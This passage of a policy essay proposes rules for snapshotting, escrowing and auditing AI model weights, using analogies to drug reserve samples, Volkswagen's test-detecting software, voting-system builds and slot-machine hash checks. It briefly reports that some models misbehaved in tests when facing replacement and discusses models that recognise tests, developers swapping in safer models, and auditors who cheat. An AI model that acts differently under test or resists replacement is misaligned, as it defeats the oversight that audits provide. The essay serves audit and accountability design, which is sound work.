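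If a site keeps no samples, the FDA may exclude its data, which may leave the study with too few participants and force the sponsor to repeat it. The FDA doesn't have to prove intent to hide anything, whereas an American court needs proof of intent before it can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable. Losing the data matters to the sponsor because it needs a valid study to get its drug approved. AI developers seldom need a regulator's approval to release a model, so they lose less if an audit result becomes unusable.

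Even with this incentive, many sites don't follow the rule. In both 2004 and 2024, the FDA wrote that its inspectors frequently found no reserve samples at the testing site. Many laboratories had returned the samples to the sponsor, and some doctors who ran studies in their own clinics didn't think the rule applied to them.

#### When the laboratory cheats

The reserve shows which products the laboratory received, but not whether the laboratory reported its measurements honestly. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes fraud at a Houston laboratory run by Cetero. The FDA concluded that more than four years of studies there might be worthless. It had approved about 100 drugs based at least partly on the laboratory's tests.

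*Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) describes a more recent case that shows how the FDA can detect such fraud from the data. Two groups of volunteers took the same two drugs one week apart. In the first group, the average peak level in the blood was 1,342 nanograms per millilitre for the generic and 416 for the brand-name drug. In the second, it was 465 for the generic and 1,094 for the brand-name drug. The FDA suspected that someone had switched samples between the groups. Inspectors also found a laboratory notebook that listed pairs of volunteers with nearly identical results. The FDA rejected all the laboratory's studies, and the companies had to repeat them elsewhere.

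An AI auditor could also falsify results, especially if it depends on the developer for future work. But if someone has kept the model, the test questions and the settings, a second auditor can repeat the test without recruiting volunteers.

### Cars that recognised the test

A reserve sample would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars it submitted for emissions tests ran the same software as the cars it sold. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched a laboratory test, in which the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

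Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without an adequate explanation.

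The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. In September 2017, the European Union began requiring road tests for new car models. At first, a car's nitrogen oxide emissions on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because traffic, weather and portable equipment make the results less precise.

For AI, the closest equivalent is to disguise audit questions as normal use of the public service. Auditors with a stored copy of the model still need to disguise their questions, because the copy might also behave differently if it detects a test.

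### Voting software built under supervision

A laboratory that examines a voting machine's source code also needs to know that the machine runs that code. A program called a compiler translates source code, the instructions programmers write, into the version the machine executes, and a dishonest manufacturer could compile different code from what the laboratory examined.

The US Election Assistance Commission, which runs the federal certification programme for voting systems, requires a "trusted build". An accredited laboratory compiles the reviewed code in a controlled environment and records hashes of the files. After certification, the laboratory deposits the source code, the finished program and copies of the build environment in an approved archive. Election officials can later compare the software on their machines with the certified version.

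The equivalent for AI would be supervising the training run, since training turns data and code into weights. This would be much harder, because training a leading model takes weeks or months. An auditor who only wants to know how a model behaves can test the finished weights instead. Supervision would be most useful in a provenance audit.

Deposited software also needs protection. In May 2021, a county clerk in Colorado let an outsider copy the hard drive of the county's election server before and after the state installed a new trusted build. Copies appeared online that August. The state barred the county from using the equipment again because officials could no longer vouch for its chain of custody.

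### Hash checks on slot machines

Gambling regulators check software after installation as well as before. An approved laboratory tests a slot machine's program, and the regulator records the program's hash. An inspector can then visit a casino, calculate the hash of the program inside a machine and compare it with the recorded one.

GLI-11, a technical standard that many gambling regulators use, requires a verification method that works independently of any software in the machine, because that software could be written to report the approved hash. A developer's statement that it still serves the audited model has the same weakness as a hash reported by the machine itself. Attestation by secure hardware is an attempt to solve this problem for AI, since an inspector can't simply open a data centre's servers and read the weights.

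Inspectors can cheat too. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his access to rig slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. An organisation that checks other companies' software therefore needs controls on its own staff.

### Face recognition software that may not be for sale

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has more control than most testers when it evaluates face recognition software. Companies send NIST their compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the companies can't see. The companies therefore can't change individual answers or train their software on the test photographs. NIST also limits how often each company can submit new software, which makes it harder to enter many versions and advertise the one that scored best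 by chance.

NIST tests face recognition software but doesn't check that companies sell the version they submitted. In its 2019 report on differences between demographic groups, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, NIST warned that the algorithms were prototypes and might not be available as finished products. A police force that buys software because of a good NIST score may get a different version. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard caused the same confusion because it differed from the version Meta released.

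### Where the comparison with AI holds

Model weights are easier to preserve than drugs. Tablets degrade and FDA testing uses them up, but a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, and an auditor can run it any number of times. A regulator, a court expert and the developer could each test an identical snapshot, whereas the FDA's reserve doesn't include enough material for the sponsor to check the agency's results.

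A hash is also more exact than chemical analysis, and it removes the need to select the stored copy at random. But the auditor has to record the hash of the tested weights independently, because the developer could otherwise supply the hash of a different model.

### Where it fails

The FDA's rule relies on the sponsor giving its product to someone else. When a sponsor runs a study itself, the FDA lets it store the reserve in its own building, in a separate area with restricted access. Only about 7% of the sites the FDA inspected from 1997 to 2002 were in-house. In AI, it would be close to the norm for the developer to hold the reserve. Developers run many of their own safety tests, and they often give outside auditors access only through a service the developer controls, so the auditor has no sample to keep.

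Theft is a much greater danger for AI models than for drug samples, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can fine-tune away its safeguards. A stolen bottle of reserve tablets holds only a few hundred doses. The FDA suggested that hospitals without suitable storage might keep reserve samples in their pharmacies, but the weights of a leading model need far stronger protection, and each additional copy gives thieves another target.

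AI models also change far more often than drugs. A generic drug can keep the same formula for years, and its maker needs the FDA's approval for major changes. A developer that updated a chatbot every two weeks would release 130 versions in five years, not counting changes to system prompts and filters. Testing every version as thoroughly as the first would be expensive, but storing every version would be much cheaper.

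American manufacturing rules require drug companies to keep samples of every batch they make for sale, in addition to the reserve from the bioequivalence study. They don't have to repeat the study for each batch. If patients report that a medicine has stopped working, the FDA can compare the batch they took with the product that passed the test.

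## What snapshot, escrow and custody rules would work?

If AI developers had to keep copies of their models, as drug companies keep samples of their batches, an investigator could compare the version that harmed someone with the version that passed the audit. Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to keep the weights of its models is the nearest thing to such a rule so far.

### Anthropic's promise

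In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all the models it has released to the public, and all those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its models to have, allows an exception in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

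Anthropic made the promise for reasons that had little to do with preserving evidence. Some users value particular models, researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones, and some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The company also thinks models might have morally relevant preferences. It called the promise a "small and low-cost first step".

An investigator could not rely on Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights. Anthropic holds the copies itself and did not promise outsiders access to them. It didn't mention keeping old system prompts or filters, and it is unclear whether every update to a model counts as a separate model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi repeats the criticism that the models' survival depends on one company, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights.

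Developers that publish their weights don't need to promise to preserve them, because anyone can keep a copy. But the weights don't show which prompts and filters a company added when it offered the same model as a service.

### What to copy

To recreate a product, an expert needs the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model could use, the code that ran it, and the sampling settings, as well as the weights. The sampling settings control how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. If the product searched a collection of documents, she also needs the documents as they were on the day in question.

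A written description is a poor substitute for the code. Cen and colleagues compare two American rulings on TrueAllele, the DNA analysis program. In 2015 a California court refused a defendant the source code, partly because published articles already explained the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access. By then experts had examined the code of a similar program, FST, and found that it ignored some locations on the DNA. The documentation didn't mention this choice, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty.

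Some evidence disappears within moments of an answer, before anyone could order a copy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of decay in which logs come next, if the company keeps them, followed by document collections, which change as people edit them. Weights and training data are the most stable, but usually only the developer has them. A rule on copying models therefore also needs a rule on logging, within the limits set by users' privacy.

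#### Training records

Settling a dispute about how a company trained a model requires more than the finished weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose a way for a customer to check that a company fine-tuned a model as agreed. The company first seals its checkpoints and its record of every step with hashes. The auditor then picks the steps to check, partly at random, and repeats those stretches of training from the saved checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning.

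Each checkpoint must include the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights, the state of the program's random number generator and its place in the data. Without them, training resumed from the same weights could go differently. The hashes show only that nobody has changed the records since they were sealed, so the auditor still has to repeat training steps to find false ones. If she repeats 10 of 200 steps chosen at random, she has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten.

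Xia and colleagues also tried checking more often the steps whose reported figures were most unusual. When the company had changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, this cut the time needed for a 90% chance of selecting a false step by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the company had skipped steps without producing unusual figures, it took 38% longer than purely random checks.

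### When to copy

A duty to preserve model versions that starts only when someone complains comes too late for many of them. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report that half of a sample of 22 retired models from three companies had lasted less than about 16 months.

A duty that applies only at release does not cover later updates or models that the developer never releases. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main model behind the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was one that OpenAI used only internally.

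A third possibility is to copy and test the system at every major change, which is when Brundage and colleagues recommend new reviews. Regulators would then have to define a major change, which is hard because even a short fine-tuning run can matter a great deal. They could avoid part of this problem by separating copying from testing. The developer would copy every set of weights that it serves to users or puts to significant internal use, along with every new prompt and filter. The regulator would still have to decide which changes required a new audit, but if it guessed wrong, someone could test the skipped version later.

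This would add little delay to urgent safety fixes, because the developer already has the old weights and only has to avoid overwriting them. At one gigabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model to a separate store takes about 33 minutes. The deposit with an outside holder could follow a few days later, as long as the developer published the hash of the new version before switching to it. Requiring a new audit before every update would cause much longer delays.

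Keeping the old copy also reduces the number of answers experts have to judge when testing the new version. If both versions give the same answer to a question, the update hasn't made that answer worse, so an auditor looking for a decline needs the correct answer only where they differ. If they differ on 4% of 10,000 questions, experts have to judge 400 of them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a test for updates that produces a short record of the tolerance, the verdict and the number of answers judged. A third party can recompute the verdict from the logs, and a single guarantee covers a long series of updates.

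Customers also need to know when a model changes. An employer that rents a hiring model usually can't copy it. Facchini proposes adding stability and notice clauses to the contracts so that the employer knows when a new audit is due. Facchini also proposes testing the same property across all successive models from a company. The preference for founders from elite universities, for example, persisted from one model to the next.

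### Who should hold the copy?

Leaving the copy with the developer is cheap and creates no new target for thieves. A published hash would stop the developer from substituting another file, but it can't restore a file the developer has deleted. Ku and Siddiqui also argue that if the developer controls the person who verifies a record, the assurance is "weaker in kind, not merely lower in degree".

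A commercial escrow agent is more independent. Companies that depend on a supplier's software already use such agents to hold its source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. But if developers choose and pay the agent, it has a reason to accommodate them. For the more demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors, and the same rule would make sense for escrow.

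A regulator has legal powers that an escrow agent lacks. But a government store of every leading developer's models would be a very attractive target for spies, and the government might want to use the models itself.

#### Splitting the key

Encryption can reduce dependence on any one holder. The developer encrypts the copy and splits the key into three shares, one each for itself, the escrow agent and the regulator. Opening the copy then requires any two of the shares.

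The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. It hides the key, s, in the equation of a straight line:

f(x) = s + ax

where a is a random number. Each holder gets one point on the line. If s is 7 and a is 3, the three points have heights of 10, 13 and 16 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Anyone with two points can draw the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

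Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least two shares is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The thieves would also need the encrypted file. The risk that two holders accidentally lose their shares follows the same formula. Two of the holders should each keep a copy of the file, because the key is useless if the only copy is lost.

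The copy is most at risk when it is opened, because someone then has the whole key. The holders can limit this risk by releasing their shares of the key only to a secure enclave that has proved which software it is running. An enclave can also compute the model's hash when the developer deposits it, and sign a statement that the encrypted file contains the model with that hash. Otherwise the escrow agent might discover years later that the file it held was meaningless.

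Even so, each deposit adds some risk of theft. A developer that serves a model to millions of people already has its weights on many machines connected to the internet, so an encrypted copy on a disconnected machine should add comparatively little risk. A copy could add considerable risk for an unreleased model stored in only one or two places, which makes a stronger case for leaving the file with the developer and giving outsiders only the hash and shares of the key.

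### Who may test it, and what about trade secrets?

A rule could limit access to accredited auditors, regulators and court-appointed experts. Developers will still worry about trade secrets, but the rule could protect these in several ways.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to restrict access for a company's own auditors: letting only some of them see the most sensitive material, having them work in a closed environment, or limiting the time and volume of their access. Outside auditors could work under the same restrictions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts.

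The auditor can check many things without holding the weights. The escrow agent can run the copy, put the auditor's questions to it and return the answers, and could also return some of the internal calculations. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models, access to the internal layer closest to the output was crucial, while more questions and larger detectors helped only modestly. Adding access to earlier layers did not always help with kinds of lies the detectors had not been trained on.

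A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a financial institution that proves to an auditor that its credit scores came from the approved model, without revealing the model's parameters. The proof shows which model produced a score, but not whether the model is fair. It also doesn't help an auditor who suspects that the developer has suppressed a dangerous ability, because she needs to fine-tune the model. She would have to do that in a closed environment and destroy the altered copy afterwards.

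If the two sides can't agree, a judge has to decide. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test based on relevance, proportionality and necessity. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals might have to provide user logs and enough computing power to query the model thoroughly, though this trade is possible only if the model still exists.

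### What a custody record must contain

A securely stored copy of a model is weak evidence if nobody can show which answers it produced. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the model version, settings, documents and serving software that produced it. They consider this a missing tool for investigating AI systems.

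Bicakci designed a similar scheme for AI systems that help assess grant applications. A signed and timestamped record links the application, the model with its scoring rules, and the result. An applicant's representative could check that the funder used the approved model without seeing the model itself.

The record must also follow the copy after the event. Ku and Siddiqui propose a preservation package for important decisions made with AI. Together with the usual practice for digital evidence, it suggests that a custody record should contain:

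1. The hash of every file in the copy, and the exact method of calculating it.
2. The dates on which each service offered this version. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services on 19 February 2026, for example, but Google Cloud's shutdown date was later.
3. The name of everyone who has held the copy or a share of the key, with the time of each transfer and both sides' signatures.
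4. Every occasion on which someone ran the copy, with the settings, the questions and the complete answers.
5. The name and signature of whoever checked the record, and whether the developer controls them.
6. The copy's present status, such as ready to run, in escrow or deleted, and any questions that nobody can answer without it.

Complete answers are necessary because a second expert can't recalculate the result from a summary. The signatures in item 3 matter most if the hash no longer matches, because they show who held the file when it last matched.

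### Why the same model may give a different answer

An intact copy may still fail to repeat a disputed answer. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. The original answer may also have depended on a web page that has changed, on stored information about the user, or on a routing system that sent the question to another model. Different chips round numbers differently, and an expert in ten years may not have the original chips. Xia and colleagues cite a program called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces a central calculation of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor, which could help if the original chips are unavailable.

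Turning off the randomness doesn't remove all variation. Ku and Siddiqui analysed an experiment in which four language models each judged 50 cases three times, at a setting meant to make them always choose the most probable word. The decision to approve or decline varied in 4 of the 200 combinations of model and case, and the wording of the reasons varied in 64. An expert who gets a different explanation on the second run therefore has no reason to suspect the copy.

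It is better to ask how often the copy gives the disputed answer. If it never does so in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about

3.84 / (3.84 + n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 runs the limit is 11%, and it takes 157 to bring it below 2.4%.

Testing the replacement model instead can badly mislead an investigator. Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to users of a Llama model it was retiring, which had 70 billion weights. The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model could write longer answers and reason step by step, and because Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison only after seeing the data. But an investigator who had only the new model might well see an applicant the old one approved as an obvious rejection.

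### A dispute from release to test

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that gave dangerous advice about two medicines had worked under such a rule. It releases version A on 1 February, publishes a hash of the weights, prompt and filters, and deposits a sealed copy with an escrow agent. The agent runs the copy in an enclave and compares its answers with those of the public service. On 24 March the developer patches the model to stop the dangerous advice. It publishes the hash of version B before the switch and deposits the new copy two days later. On 10 June a user complains about an answer he received on 2 March.

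The custody record shows that version A was in service on 2 March. The auditor asks pharmacists for 1,000 new questions about pairs of medicines that are dangerous together. Neither version can have been trained on these questions, because the developer froze both before the pharmacists wrote them. Version A labels the pair safe in 80 answers, and version B does so in 10.

Since both versions answered the same questions, she can also compare them one question at a time. The patch corrected 74 answers and introduced 4 new errors. The error rate therefore fell by 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

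1.96 × √(74 + 4 − (74 − 4)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

Then she runs the user's conversation 500 times on version A, with the prompt and documents from 2 March, and gets the dangerous advice 60 times. The user can now show that the answer he got was not a one-off, and the developer can show that its repair worked, which it could not have done convincingly if it had overwritten version A.

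| Step | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the hash at release | Presenting a different model later as version A | Publishing the hash of a model that users never got |
| Deposit a sealed copy | Destroying the only copy | Leaving out a filter, tool or document |
| Compare the copy with the public service | Depositing an obviously different model | Depositing a close relative, or serving another model to a few users |
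| Record and deposit the patched version | Denying that the model changed | Making a change and not recording it |
| Suspend deletion after the complaint | Routine deletion of relevant logs and copies | Never having logged the answers |
| Test both versions with fresh questions | Training for the test, or testing only the repaired model | A model that recognises tests, and rare or suppressed behaviour |

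#### If the developer deposits a different model

The greatest weakness of these rules is that a developer could deposit a safer model than the one it serves to users, and the hash, seal and custody record would all still be valid.

Comparing the copy with the public service makes this harder if the agent disguises its questions as ordinary use and repeats the comparison from time to time. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use statistical signatures for the same purpose. Unlike most outsiders, the agent can run the deposited model in every permitted configuration, so it doesn't need the developer to supply the reference answers.

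Auditors can also check the deposited model against users' saved conversations. An auditor can calculate the probability that the deposited model would produce each word of an answer that a user received. If a different model wrote the answer, the answer will often contain words that the deposited model would almost never produce. The auditor needs to know the system prompt and be sure that the user didn't edit the conversation.

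A close relative of the deposited model could still pass both checks if it were served only to a small group of users. Requiring a signed attestation from secure hardware would expose it, provided users' software rejected answers that lacked one. Brundage and colleagues describe a top level of audit designed to catch such deliberate deception, with tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and unannounced inspections. In January 2026 they considered this level not yet feasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if investment started soon.

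### What would it cost?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Suppose storage costs $25 per terabyte a month. One copy then costs $50 a month, or $6,000 over ten years. A developer that released a new version every two weeks for five years would have 130 versions, and would pay $780,000 to keep one copy of each for ten years. Many updates would cost far less to store, because a developer that fine-tunes only a small set of added weights has to store only those.

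Auditing every version would cost much more than storing it, even if storage cost ten times the assumed price. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the lower figure, 130 audits would cost $39 million.

Training checkpoints are larger. If the training program keeps two additional four-byte numbers for each weight, a checkpoint of the same model takes up ten terabytes. Storing 100 checkpoints from one training run would then take 1,000 terabytes and cost $25,000 a month at the assumed price. A rule might therefore require keeping the full set of checkpoints for only a short period, and after that only the dataset, the final weights and the hashes.

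Running the copy costs more than storing it. Holding two terabytes of weights takes 11 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory to process text. On 16 GPUs at an assumed $4 an hour each, nine and a half hours of testing cost as much as a year of storage. Someone also has to keep the old software working on new machines.

Anthropic considers it cheap to preserve weights, but the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired this model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to others on request. The company has not promised to do the same for other models. A preservation rule doesn't have to require public access, since a copy that nobody has run for years is still useful if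 an expert can start it when a dispute arises.

The cost of security is harder to estimate because it depends on who might want to steal the model. The holder needs vetted staff, offline machines and regular checks on both, and much of this costs the same for one model as for a hundred. Sharing an escrow agent would therefore save developers money, but it would also put many models in one place.

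The burden on small developers would be fairly light. A company that fine-tunes a public model can record the hash of the original and store only its own changes, which may fit on a memory stick. A $300,000 audit would be much harder for it to afford. A rule could also exempt small companies from outside escrow, unless they offer risky products such as medical advice, and let them keep their own copies, which could be checked against a published hash.

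### How long, and what if the copy is missing?

The FDA requires laboratories to keep drug samples for five years, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documentation for ten. A ten-year retention period would also cover most claims under the EU's product liability rules, because those claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market.

It would be safer to start the retention period when a version leaves service than when it is released. One model in Ku and Siddiqui's sample lasted 40 months, so a five-year period starting at its release would have left only 20 months after its retirement. If a lawsuit or investigation is under way, the holder should keep the copy until the lawsuit or investigation ends.

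The mildest consequence of a missing copy is that the audit of that version no longer counts. Brundage and colleagues already recommend that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would hurt a developer that needs a valid audit to sell its product, but it would have little effect on one that has already retired the model.

If the model at issue in a lawsuit is missing, the court could presume that it had the alleged fault and let the developer rebut this with other evidence. The presumption would have to apply even without proof of intent, because otherwise a developer that expected a bad result would gain by losing the copy. Published hashes would make this rule fairer than it would be today, because the injured person could prove that the version had existed and the developer would have known from the start which files it had to keep.

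The rule should also distinguish between a developer that never made the deposit and one whose escrow agent lost it. The presumption shouldn't apply if the agent's records show that it received a working copy. This exemption would give even an honest developer a reason to prefer an outside holder, because an accidental loss on its own premises would still count against it.
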